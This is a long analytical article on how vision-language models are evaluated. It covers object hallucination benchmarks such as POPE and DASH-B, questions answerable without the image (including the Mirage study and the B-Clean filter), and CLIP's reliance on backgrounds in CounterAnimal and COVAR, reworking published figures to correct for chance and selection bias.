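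PaliGemma has the best true negative rate of the seven on POPE and the second worst on DASH-B, while LLaVA-NeXT (Llama) goes from worst to best. This is weak evidence that POPE ranks models backwards, because DASH searched for images that fool PaliGemma and the Vicuna and Mistral versions of LLaVA-NeXT, which puts those three at a disadvantage. The seven are also the lowest-scoring models on the leaderboard, and selecting models that way can distort a correlation. The Ovis2 models and LLaVA-NeXT (Llama) provide fairer evidence because they were not used in the search, and they still reported the absent object in 63% to 73% of the DASH-B images.

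### A failure can exist without being common

The 48.6% figure comes from images chosen because they fool VLMs, so it does not measure how often VLMs correctly reject absent objects in ordinary use. DASH first searched billions of images for ones that fool a particular VLM. The selection for DASH-B then kept only the images that fooled both Llama 3.2-VL and Qwen2-VL. If about 11% of the images that DASH finds fool Llama 3.2-VL, that requirement alone removes roughly nine in ten, and requiring them to fool Qwen2-VL as well can only remove more.

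However, the models behind the 48.6% figure were not used to choose between those images, so their chance errors did not affect which ones were included. If they shared no weaknesses with Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, they would have done about as well on DASH-B as on other web images. The drop is therefore good evidence that VLMs from different developers share a weakness.

This reply establishes that the failure exists outside COCO. It does not establish that the failure is common, and the gap between the two claims can be put in numbers. Let *f* be the share of questions about absent objects, in ordinary use, that would fool both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. The three open models fail on 51.4% of such questions in DASH-B. If DASH-B is representative of them, these models' overall false-positive rate is at least

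0.514 × *f*.

Hallucinations of this kind affect at least 0.5% of such questions if *f* is one in a hundred, but the minimum is only 0.0005% if *f* is one in a hundred thousand. DASH-B does not include an estimate of *f*, so its results are compatible with either value.

DASH's total of 950,000 hallucinations mainly shows how long and how well it searched, not how often the models hallucinate. Three VLMs, 380 objects and five billion images make about 5.7 trillion possible questions, and 950,000 is about one in six million of these. The true share of questions that produce hallucinations is certainly higher, since DASH looked at only a tiny part of the image collection.

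POPE's 4% is closer in form to an ordinary error rate, because its questions were not chosen based on any model's mistakes. But it covers only 80 kinds of object in COCO photographs, with absent objects chosen by a fixed rule. Neither benchmark reproduces the mix of questions people ask a VLM. Someone who asks whether there is a ladle in a picture is probably looking at a picture of a kitchen. If users mostly ask about objects that would fit the scene, false positives will be more common in practice than in a random sample of images and objects.

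As a control, a researcher could ask the same VLMs about the same objects in randomly chosen ReLAION images, after people had checked that the objects were absent. If the true negative rate was also about 96%, the fall to 48.6% would be due to the search, and POPE would be a fair guide to typical images. If the rate was 80%, POPE would be missing a failure that is common on web images, perhaps because POPE's photographs or objects are too familiar to the models.

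### Training on the hallucinations

Augustin and colleagues also fine-tuned PaliGemma on images that DASH had found for it. They used DASH-B and three benchmarks built without DASH (AMBER, R-Bench and POPE) to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, and concluded that the training reduces object hallucination.

The exact gain on DASH-B is unclear because the paper gives two baselines. PaliGemma's accuracy before the training is 62.0% in one table and 56.4% in two others. The 5.6-point difference is large enough to matter when judging the improvement.

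An improvement in accuracy on DASH-B could also come from a change in how readily the model answers "yes". PaliGemma recognises 97.7% of the present objects in DASH-B but rejects only 26.4% of the absent ones, and its accuracy of 62.0% is the average of the two. Switching a fifth of its "yes" answers to "no" at random would not raise that average, because it would then reject 41% of the absent objects but recognise only 78% of the present ones, for an average just under 60%. But if the model is less confident in its incorrect "yes" answers than in its correct ones, raising the confidence required for a "yes" could improve its score without making it any better at telling whether an object is present.

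AMBER and R-Bench are better tests than DASH-B of whether the training taught something general, because DASH-B's images come from the same web collection and search as the training images. POPE is less suitable because PaliGemma already rejected 96.9% of the absent objects there, so the training could gain at most about three points on those questions. Most of PaliGemma's mistakes on POPE were missed objects, as it recognised only 77.3% of those that POPE lists as present, or 86.7% with RePOPE's labels. If fine-tuning made the model less likely to say that an object is present, its POPE score might well fall even if it hallucinated less.

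### Evidence from newer models

Most of these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published DASH-B scores for models released in 2026. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, has a page called *Discriminative Hallucination Detection on DASH* with scores dated March 2026, probably for DASH-B. It lists accuracies of 74.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 68.3% for InternVL-3.5-8B and 55.8% for the larger InternVL-3.5-14B. These models are from 2025, and an aggregator's figures are less reliable than those in the original papers, but they suggest that larger models are not always better at avoiding hallucinations on such images.

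*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tests some newer open models in a different way. It takes POPE questions about objects that are present and uses Gemini 3 to replace the object in the photograph with something unrelated, which changes the right answer from "yes" to "no". Three sizes of Qwen3-VL still answered "yes" 27% to 35% of the time, InternVL3-8B 37%, Gemma-3-12B 50% and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B 63%. On the unedited photographs, all of these models had answered "yes" to between 93% and 99% of the questions.

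The starting photographs came from POPE, not from a search for errors, so these rates do not have the selection bias that affects DASH-B. They may still be too high, because if a photograph shows four chairs and the edit replaces one, "yes" is still the right answer to a question about chairs. The edits also leave the object's usual surroundings in place, so the rates describe scenes where the missing object would be expected, much as in POPE's adversarial questions.

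Leading closed models still have some problems with object hallucination. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tested 29 models on questions about the presence, number, attributes and positions of objects across several images. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still showed distinct patterns of failure. This result cannot be compared with POPE's 4% or DASH-B's 51%, because both models were released in 2025 and questions about several images require memory and comparison that POPE does not.

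## How questions answerable without the image mislead both tests

A model can answer some questions about a photograph without seeing it. If the kitchen researcher asks how many mugs hang on "the full six-hook rack", a VLM can answer "six" from the wording alone, and the answer is marked correct even if the VLM cannot count overlapping mugs. If a benchmark and an external set both contain many questions that leak their answers this way, a model can score well on both despite a visual weakness.

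### How a leak changes the excess

Questions whose wording gives away the answer shrink the excess failure rate, much as lucky guesses on yes/no questions do. If the wording gives away a share *b* of the answers in both groups, the excess shrinks to (1 − *b*) times its true size. If the true excess is 40 points in both sources, the researcher's conclusion depends on which source contains such questions.

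| Where the wording gives away half the answers | Excess in COCO | Excess in the external set | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither set | 40 points | 40 points | The failure returned in full |
| External set only | 40 points | 20 points | The failure is weaker in the new source |
| COCO only | 20 points | 40 points | The failure is stronger in the new source |
| Both sets | 20 points | 20 points | The sets agree that the failure is moderate |

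The problem is hardest to notice when both tests contain the same kinds of questions answerable without the image, because their agreement looks like confirmation. This can easily happen if the same language model wrote both sets of questions, or if both rely on the same everyday facts. Most toilets are white in any collection of photographs, so a VLM that answers "white" without looking will do well on questions about toilet colour in both tests.

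Leaks can also make a nonexistent failure appear real. If the VLM miscounts 40% of the time whether or not the objects overlap, but the wording reveals half the answers in the control group only, the error rate will be 40% for overlapping objects and 20% for the control group. The researcher would find an excess of 20 points that overlap did not cause.

### The no-image test

The no-image test measures leaks by asking a benchmark's questions without the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran it on four VLMs released in 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). They sent each question with its usual instructions but left out the image or video, without telling the model it was missing.

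VLMs often answer questions about an image even when it is missing. In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about images that did not exist. On average, models answered more than 60% of them without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing doubt. With common benchmark instructions, most models did so for 90% to 100% of the questions. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, for example, Gemini 3 Pro answered ninety-eight people. The paper calls such an answer a "mirage".

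For each model and benchmark, the mirage score is

accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

Each model scored between 70% and 80% on average. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

These scores make the leaks look larger than they are, because they give credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 40% of four-option questions right without the images and 50% with them. Its mirage score is 0.8, but guessing alone would get 25%. If *c* is the chance rate, *A*₀ the accuracy without images and *A*₁ the accuracy with them, the corrected score is

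(*A*₀ − *c*)/(*A*₁ − *c*) = (0.40 − 0.25)/(0.50 − 0.25) = 0.6.

The problem is worse for yes/no questions. A model that scores 70% with images and 50% without has a mirage score of 0.71, even though it may have learned nothing from the wording and only been guessing. The VQA-RAD questions used here are all yes/no, which may be one reason the medical benchmarks have such high mirage scores.

The paper gives enough detail to calculate both scores for three of the models and three of the benchmarks. Random guessing would score 20% on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options per question, and 25% on MMMU-Pro, which has four.

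| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
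| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The correction lowers the average of these nine scores from 0.63 to 0.47. That is still a large leak, especially on MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could answer. But the table contradicts the paper's claim that accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them in every pairing of model and benchmark. The gain was larger for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

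### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a model to exploit leaks. They took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of four-option questions about chest X-rays. On ReXVQA's private test set, it beat every leading VLM they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions.

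This is strong evidence that ReXVQA's questions contain patterns that reveal the answers, and that a model can score highly without being able to read X-rays. But it is not evidence that the leading VLMs ignored the X-rays, because the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions produced in the same way as the test questions, while the radiologists and, presumably, the VLMs had not. Fine-tuning a similar model with the images included would show how much the X-rays add once a model has learned the patterns.

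The result also shows why new images alone are not enough for an external test. The patterns still worked on the unseen questions in the private test set. The same patterns would probably work on X-rays from a different hospital if the questions were generated in the same way.

### Asking for a guess or leaving out the image

Researchers often look for questions answerable without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with silently omitting the image, using GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. The model was less accurate on all three when asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it was more accurate with silent omission in 23 of the 30 subjects and less accurate in five.

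They suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, while a model that behaves as if it had an image also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. They also found that Gemini 3 Pro did better without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which fits this idea. But the explanation is uncertain because they also told GPT-5.1 to write down its reasons when they asked it to guess, which may have affected its answers.

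A researcher who only asks models to guess may underestimate how many questions they can answer without the image. Leaving out the image without telling the model can also produce an underestimate, if the model refuses to answer because the image is missing. It is therefore safer to try both.

A third method is to supply the wrong image. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, replaced each image with one from another question, arguing that blank images are so unusual that models may respond unpredictably. They also ran the opposite test, giving the model the right image and answer options with the wrong question. They compared both results with a baseline in which both the image and the question were wrong.

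One study tested 23 multiple-choice benchmarks, taking the majority answer of three Cambrian-1 models released in 2024. With only the right question, accuracy was above the baseline by 35 points on AI2D (school diagrams), 26 on GQA and 11 on MMMU. With only the right image, it was 41 points above the baseline on MMBench, a general benchmark. Only four benchmarks (POPE, MME, V* and a set of COCO questions) seemed to need both the image and the question.

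A model can answer correctly without the right question if only one answer option fits the picture. If a photograph shows six mugs and nothing else that could be counted, "six" is the obvious choice whatever the question was. This kind of leak can hide a failure to connect the question with the right part of the image, but not a failure to see the image, since the model has to see the mugs to choose "six" on this basis.

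Madaan and colleagues conclude that attempts to remove text leaks have often introduced image leaks. They show that many newer benchmarks have image leaks, but the cause is less certain because they compared different benchmarks rather than versions of the same one before and after a repair. They also found that the COCO questions leaked little overall, but that models reached substantial accuracy from the text alone on those about relative location. An external set on relative location could therefore leak badly even if it came from a benchmark that had passed the no-image test as a whole.

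### How B-Clean filters a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for removing questions that leak.

1. Each model under comparison answers the whole benchmark with the images silently omitted.
2. The researcher removes every question that at least one of the models got right.
3. As an optional step, she trains a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the ones just removed, and also removes the test questions that this model gets right.
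4. All the models answer the remaining questions with the images.

Without the optional step, B-Clean kept about a quarter of the questions in each benchmark when applied to GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models. It kept 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro.

Chance accounts for much of this loss. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, point out that if *M* models guess evenly among *N* options, the probability that at least one is right is

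1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*M*.

If three models guess independently at random, the chance that at least one answers a question correctly is 49% with five options and 58% with four. B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a benchmark that had no leaks. It discarded 77% of MicroVQA, so MicroVQA does have leaks, but lucky guesses could account for most of the discarded questions.

GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the filtering, below the 20% expected from guessing. Part of the shortfall may be noise, because only 240 questions remained. But the filter also removes every question that GPT-5.1 guessed correctly from the text alone. If the model falls back on the same guess when it cannot interpret an image, that guess will always be wrong on the remaining questions.

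After filtering, the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that leaks had distorted the original order. In both cases, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, but they ended up only one or two points apart, which is well within sampling error. The stronger evidence is that GPT-5.1's original eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro disappeared.

### How many questions leak, and how many have bad labels

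Joshi and colleagues at DatologyAI looked for both problems while building DatBench, a cleaned collection of 33 existing datasets. They gave the questions, without the images, to 27 VLMs with 1 to 10 billion parameters. Some questions could be answered from general knowledge, such as how many stages there are in a mosquito's development. Others needed only arithmetic, such as how often the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30.

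The filter discarded a question if enough models answered it correctly, with a different threshold for each dataset. It removed 54% of the 471,120 questions, including 72% of those in the "general" group, 42% of the counting questions and 19% of the spatial ones.

About 97% of the "general" group came from VQAv2, for which one correct answer from any of the 27 models was enough to discard a question. The 72% is therefore the share that at least one model got right. VQAv2 has many yes/no questions, and if 27 models guessed independently, at least one would almost certainly be right on each of them, so a typical model would have answered far fewer than 72% correctly.

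Comparing average accuracy with and without images avoids this problem. Joshi and colleagues found that images raised accuracy by 60 points in counting but only 13 in mathematics and 15 in spatial reasoning. They interpret the small gains as evidence that models answer from the text. That is plausible for mathematics, where nearly half the questions were solvable without the image. It is less convincing for spatial reasoning. Most of the models scored below 20% on the original spatial questions even with the images, and a model that cannot use an image gains little from it, whether or not the question can be answered from the text alone.

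To find bad labels, GPT-5.2 checked the reference answer to each question that every model got wrong with the image. It rejected a question if the reference answer was wrong, the wording was ambiguous or the image was too unclear. This removed 3% of all questions, but 24% of MMMU-Pro and 42% of the spatial group, where poor resolution was a common problem.

The true rates could be higher or lower. GPT-5.2 was instructed to reject an answer when in doubt, which probably led it to discard some good questions. But it never saw a mislabelled question if any of the models gave the wrong reference answer. Models are more likely to do this when the reference answer matches what people expect. If a photograph shows a blue toilet and the reference answer is "white", a model that guesses "white" without using the image is marked right, while one that looks and answers "blue" is marked wrong.

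### When the scenery gives the answer away

A benchmark can pass the no-image test without requiring a model to see the object a question is about. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and colleagues tested seven open VLMs on POPE's questions about whether an object is present. The models scored between 94% and 98% with the image and between 50% and 57% without it, where chance is 50%, so the wording of POPE's questions reveals very little about the answers.

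They then damaged the images instead of removing them. The models still scored between 76% and 81% on POPE with three-quarters of each image blacked out. In another test, they took questions whose right answer had been "yes" and covered only the object. The table shows how often the seven models still answered "yes".

| Image | POPE | MME |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% to 99% | 74% to 85% |
| Object's outline filled with black | 67% to 94% | 48% to 65% |
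| Whole rectangle around the object blacked out | 44% to 84% | 20% to 45% |

A mug-shaped black patch still looks like a mug, which helps explain why the rectangle had more effect. A photograph may also contain a second mug that the researchers did not cover. Even so, the "yes" answers on POPE suggest the models rely heavily on the surroundings. A kettle and a row of saucers make a mug likely, and the no-image test cannot detect this clue because it removes the kettle and saucers too.

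The paper reports that accuracy also fell close to chance on the other benchmarks without the images. This is true of MME, where the models scored between 50% and 56% on yes/no questions, but on A-OKVQA they scored between 38% and 51%. If the study used that benchmark's standard four options, chance is 25%, so the text reveals a good deal about the answers. POPE and A-OKVQA both use COCO photographs, so the difference between them must come from the questions and answer options.

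Lan and colleagues also let the models answer "unknown". Without an image, no model chose this more than 11% of the time, but when heavy noise covered the image, Gemma-3-12B chose it 78% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 81%. These two models can apparently recognise when an image is too noisy to use but not when it is missing, so researchers can't rely on a VLM to report that a photograph failed to load.

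### Whether the model used the image when it had one

A correct answer without the image does not prove that the model ignores the image when it has one. A person can guess that a toilet is white, then look and see that it is. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. The no-image test measures whether the questions can be answered without the image, and a model may reach its answers another way when the image is provided.

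The accuracy a model gains from seeing images gives only a lower limit on how often they matter. GPT-5.1 scored 17.7 points higher on MicroVQA with the images than without them. Apart from random variation between runs, the images must have changed its answer on at least 17.7% of the questions. They may also have influenced its reasoning on many others where the answer stayed the same.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for more direct evidence inside two open VLMs, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model's response without the image stated that it needed one. They trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict the label from the model's internal activity while the image was present. To stop the probes from predicting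 the label from the topic alone, they reworded each question four times and used pairs with the same image but different labels.

A linear probe trained on all three benchmarks together was right 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the response reached 65% and 52%. So the models' internal activity seems to contain some information about the label beyond what is in the words, but not much.

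Another probe compared the model's activity with and without the image and reached 92% for Ovis. This figure is less informative than it looks because the label depends on how the model responded without the image, so the probe may partly be detecting that response.

The main difficulty is that the label does not show whether the model used the image. Someone who guesses "white" without the image and then sees a white toilet would give the same answer both times, and so be labelled "mirage-like". Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are approximate and their evidence is correlational.

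They also propose that mirages arise either because a model answers from the text alone or because it forms an internal representation of an image that is not there. To separate these causes, they measured how much the question changed the log probability of the correct answer, compared with the prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average change was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The VQA-RAD questions therefore made the correct answer less likely on average, yet the model often gave similar responses with and without the image. If these responses come from imagined images, removing leaks from the text will not prevent them. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, which they would need to test by altering the model's internal activity and observing the effect.

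For now, changing the image gives clearer evidence than removing it. If a model still answers "white" when the photograph shows a blue toilet, it has not used the image properly. *NaturalBench* has this advantage because it asks each question about two photographs with different answers.

### Screening an external set

The kitchen researcher should first remove phrases such as "the full six-hook rack" from her questions. If she also asks the identical question about equal numbers of photographs with three, four, five, six and seven mugs, no fixed answer can score above 20%. Her matched controls contain the same number of mugs as the overlap photographs, so any remaining leak should affect both groups about equally. It would then shrink the excess but not create one.

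Removing answer options may also help. When Joshi and colleagues made AI2D's multiple-choice questions open-ended, average accuracy fell from 78% to 41%. Accuracy fell partly because models could no longer pick the right option by luck, and partly because producing an answer is harder than recognising one.

Next, she should run the no-image test on the finished questions, once with the photographs silently omitted, once with a request to guess, and once with a photograph of a different kitchen. She should report the accuracy beside the chance rate, separately for the overlap photographs and the controls. If she has enough questions, she can also train a text-only model on half of them and test it on the other half, since ReXVQA showed how much a model can learn from unnoticed patterns. Finally, she can cover the mugs in some of the photographs and check whether the VLM still gets the count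 right, perhaps by using the number of saucers.

A low score on these tests, as on the questions Singla and colleagues wrote, does not mean that every wrong answer is a guess.

If the test does reveal a leak, she would bias the comparison by deleting the questions that the VLMs she plans to compare answered correctly without the photographs. Suppose she has 100 photographs, 20 for each count of mugs from three to seven. Models A and B both count correctly half the time, whatever the number of mugs. Otherwise, A always answers four and B always answers five. Each scores 60% on the full set.

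Without the photographs, A always answers "four", so screening with A removes all 20 photographs of four mugs. On the other 80, "four" is never right, and A scores 50%. B's usual guess is right for a quarter of them, so B scores 62.5%. B now appears much better than A, although they count equally well. Screening with both models would make their scores equal again, at 50%, but a third model with the same ability that guesses "six" would then score 67%. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores from B-Clean with those of models that were not used in the filtering.

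Deleting questions can also make the remaining images harder to interpret on average. If VLMs tend to guess small numbers, the deleted photographs will mostly show small groups of mugs, which are easier to count. The error rate on the remaining questions would then be higher even if none of the deleted answers had been guesses.

She can avoid most of these problems by screening with models she will not test, and by rewriting a leaking question for every photograph that uses it instead of deleting individual items. If she has to delete a photograph, she should also delete its matched control and report the results before and after the deletions.

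## When the external set differs in more than its source

An external set usually differs from the original benchmark in more than the source of its photographs. The new photographs may show smaller objects, the questions may call for a different kind of answer, and the labellers may have followed different rules. Matched controls cancel such a difference only if it adds the same number of errors to both groups.

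Suppose the labellers of the kitchen researcher's external set counted a mug only if at least half of it was visible. The rule doesn't affect the count when mugs stand apart. But when mugs overlap, a VLM that counts every mug it can see will often be marked wrong, and the researcher will find extra errors on overlapping mugs that come from the labelling rule.

Object size can also mislead her if she has not matched it between the overlap photographs and the controls. Suppose the VLM miscounts 60% of photographs with small mugs and 20% of those with large ones, however the mugs are arranged. If 80% of the overlap photographs and 20% of the controls show small mugs, the error rates will be 52% and 28%, a difference of 24 points even though overlap has no effect. The difference would disappear in a source where size and overlap were unrelated, and she might conclude that the failure was peculiar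 to COCO.

### How CounterAnimal chose its photographs

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang, Lin and colleagues tested whether CLIP models recognise animals partly by their surroundings. They built a benchmark called CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They downloaded 300 to 800 photographs of each animal, discarded unclear ones by hand, and labelled each background as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass or sky.

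The backgrounds are labelled by content, but Wang and colleagues used a model's errors to choose which ones to compare. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept an animal only if accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the animal's "easy" group, and the one with the lowest became its "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. For polar bears, the model was right 97.6% of the time on snow and 70.9% on grass.

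Comparing the best group with the worst exaggerates the difference. If the model recognised animals 70% of the time against every background, and there were four backgrounds with 130 photographs each, the best and worst groups would still differ by about eight points on average, which is above the five-point threshold.

The next table gives results for some of the models, which had to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 class names. In the model names, B and L stand for base and large, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the model divides an image into. The last column comes from a second version of the benchmark, for which Wang and colleagues used an ImageNet classifier to choose the groups.

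| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Drop, groups chosen by ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (chose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's data | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 11.8 |
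| ViT-B/32 classifier | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 classifier | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 18.4 |

The model used to choose the groups had the largest drop, as expected from selection bias. But the other 27 CLIP models that Wang and colleagues tested also did worse on the hard photographs, by 6.6 to 24.2 points, so the difference between the groups is not limited to one model.

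The comparison with ImageNet classifiers is much less secure. On the original benchmark, the classifiers' drops are smaller than those of CLIP models of the same design, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are more robust to these backgrounds. When the groups were chosen using an ImageNet classifier, the order reversed for ViT-B/32, while the ViT-B/16 classifier's drop fell between those of the two CLIP models of that design. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of model have learned to rely on different backgrounds. They may be right, but Phang and colleagues found that language models tend to look worse on sets filtered using closely related models, and the same could be happening here.

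The answer options may also favour the ImageNet classifiers, which learned to choose among exactly these 1,000 names. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) found that ImageNet-trained models beat CLIP models on most of their robustness tests, and suggested that this was because all the tests used ImageNet's classes.

Answer format makes results harder to interpret for VLMs that answer in text. LLaVA-1.5, choosing from 20 names, scored 40.1% on the easy photographs and 30.1% on the hard ones. Wang and colleagues note that this drop is smaller than those of CLIP models. The CLIP model that LLaVA-1.5 uses as its image encoder fell from 87.6% to 75.2% when given the same 20 names. LLaVA-1.5's drop in points is smaller largely because it had fewer correct answers to begin with; it lost 25% of them, while the CLIP model lost 14% of its own.

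### When the animal changes with the background

The CLIP model used to choose the groups recognised 87.8% of the easy vulture photographs, which show the birds against the sky, and 41.8% of the hard ones, which show them in trees. But the birds' pose changes along with the background, since a vulture in the sky has its wings spread and a vulture in a tree usually has them folded. Flamingos also change pose between their easy background, water, and their hard one, sky.

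Arctic foxes and ptarmigans are white in winter and mostly brown or grey in summer. For both, snow is the easy background and grass is the hard one, so a photograph on the hard background will often show an animal that looks more like related species.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence that rare backgrounds matter. They searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for each animal and counted the backgrounds among the 100 closest results. The easy background was more common for 36 of 44 animals. The exceptions include the arctic fox, with 26 results on grass and 23 on snow, and the ptarmigan, with 15 on grass and 13 on snow. If those results are typical of CLIP's training data, an unfamiliar background does not explain why the grass photographs of these two animals are harder.

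CounterAnimal's drop in accuracy from its easy group to its hard group is an excess failure rate with poorly matched controls. The two groups contain the same species, but the animals often differ in pose, coat or position, and any of these differences could make the hard group harder to classify.

### Taking the background away

If background alone caused the drop, removing it from every photograph should close the gap between the groups. Two papers tried this. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) used a program to outline the objects in each photograph, then placed the animal on plain grey and enlarged it. It also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the whole photograph and a mask marking the animal. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024) cropped each photograph to a rectangle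 around the animal and tested SigLIP2, a newer CLIP-type model.

| What the model saw | Model | Gap with ordinary photographs | Gap after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal on grey, enlarged | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 15.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Whole photograph, animal marked | AlphaCLIP | 17.0 points | 15.2 points |
| Rectangle around the animal | SigLIP2 | 6.1 points | 5.8 points |

Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may be 8 to 10 points harder whatever the background. The first row is the best evidence for this. The AlphaCLIP result is weaker evidence because that model still receives the background as input.

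The fall from 15.0 to 8.5 points does not isolate the background's effect either, since enlarging the animals also removes differences in their size. The result also depends on the outlines, as the gap fell only to 12.7 points with a less accurate outlining program. In both cases, Rubinstein and colleagues used the correct answer to pick the best outline from several candidates, but a method that did not need the answer gave a gap of 8.8 points, close to the 8.5.

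Janouskova and colleagues had expected removing the background to help much more with the hard photographs. They attribute the small change partly to animals that are difficult to locate, such as thin spiders, and partly to how CounterAnimal was built. They also ran the opposite test, blanking out the animal and keeping the background. SigLIP2 still named 84.0% of the animals in the easy group and 75.9% in the hard group. The blank area kept the animal's outline, which helps explain these results, because an animal such as a flamingo is easy to recognise from its outline.

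### Errors that come from looking at the animal

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to identify the part of each photograph that led CLIP to the wrong answer. Their method groups the patches of an image into clusters of similar content, such as an animal's body or the water around it. It then hides each cluster from the model in turn and measures how far the similarity score for the chosen class falls. It treats the clusters whose removal lowers the score most as the evidence for the answer. A separate program outlines the animal, and an error counts as background-driven if the evidence lies mainly outside that outline.

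They applied this to a CLIP ViT-B/16 model, which misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group. These errors therefore account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference. GPT-4o judged about 60% of the mistakes on CounterAnimal to be confusions between look-alikes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

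These figures probably understate the background's effect, because the method locates the evidence for a wrong answer but doesn't test whether another background would have changed it. Suppose CLIP can't reliably distinguish a white bear from a brown one in dim light, but snow in the picture makes it more likely to predict "polar bear". On grass, without that cue, it relies on the bear's appearance and predicts "brown bear". The method would record a confusion between look-alikes because the evidence lies on the animal, even though CLIP would have classified the same bear correctly on snow.

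### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built a second benchmark, COVAR, to vary the background separately from other features. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place the object in each photograph against 20 new backgrounds, producing 33,000 images. They then made 11 variants of each image: four with the object at a different size, two from another viewpoint, two flipped, one rotated, one cropped and one shifted. This brought the total to 396,000 images.

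With new backgrounds alone, the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for three classes and fell by more than 50 points for three others. Because the original photographs were real and the new images were generated, some of the loss could come from Emu2's changes to the object or from an artificial look. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the claim that background matters little than it seems. A swan on a generated lake would be a better control for a swan in a generated kitchen than the original photograph.

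The other changes start from the generated images, so the comparisons between them are fairer. The next table shows five of the eight subsets for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. The last column multiplies the error rate by the share of errors driven by the background.

| Change | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
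| Also cropped | 54.8% | 13.1% | 5.9% |
| Also flipped vertically | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |
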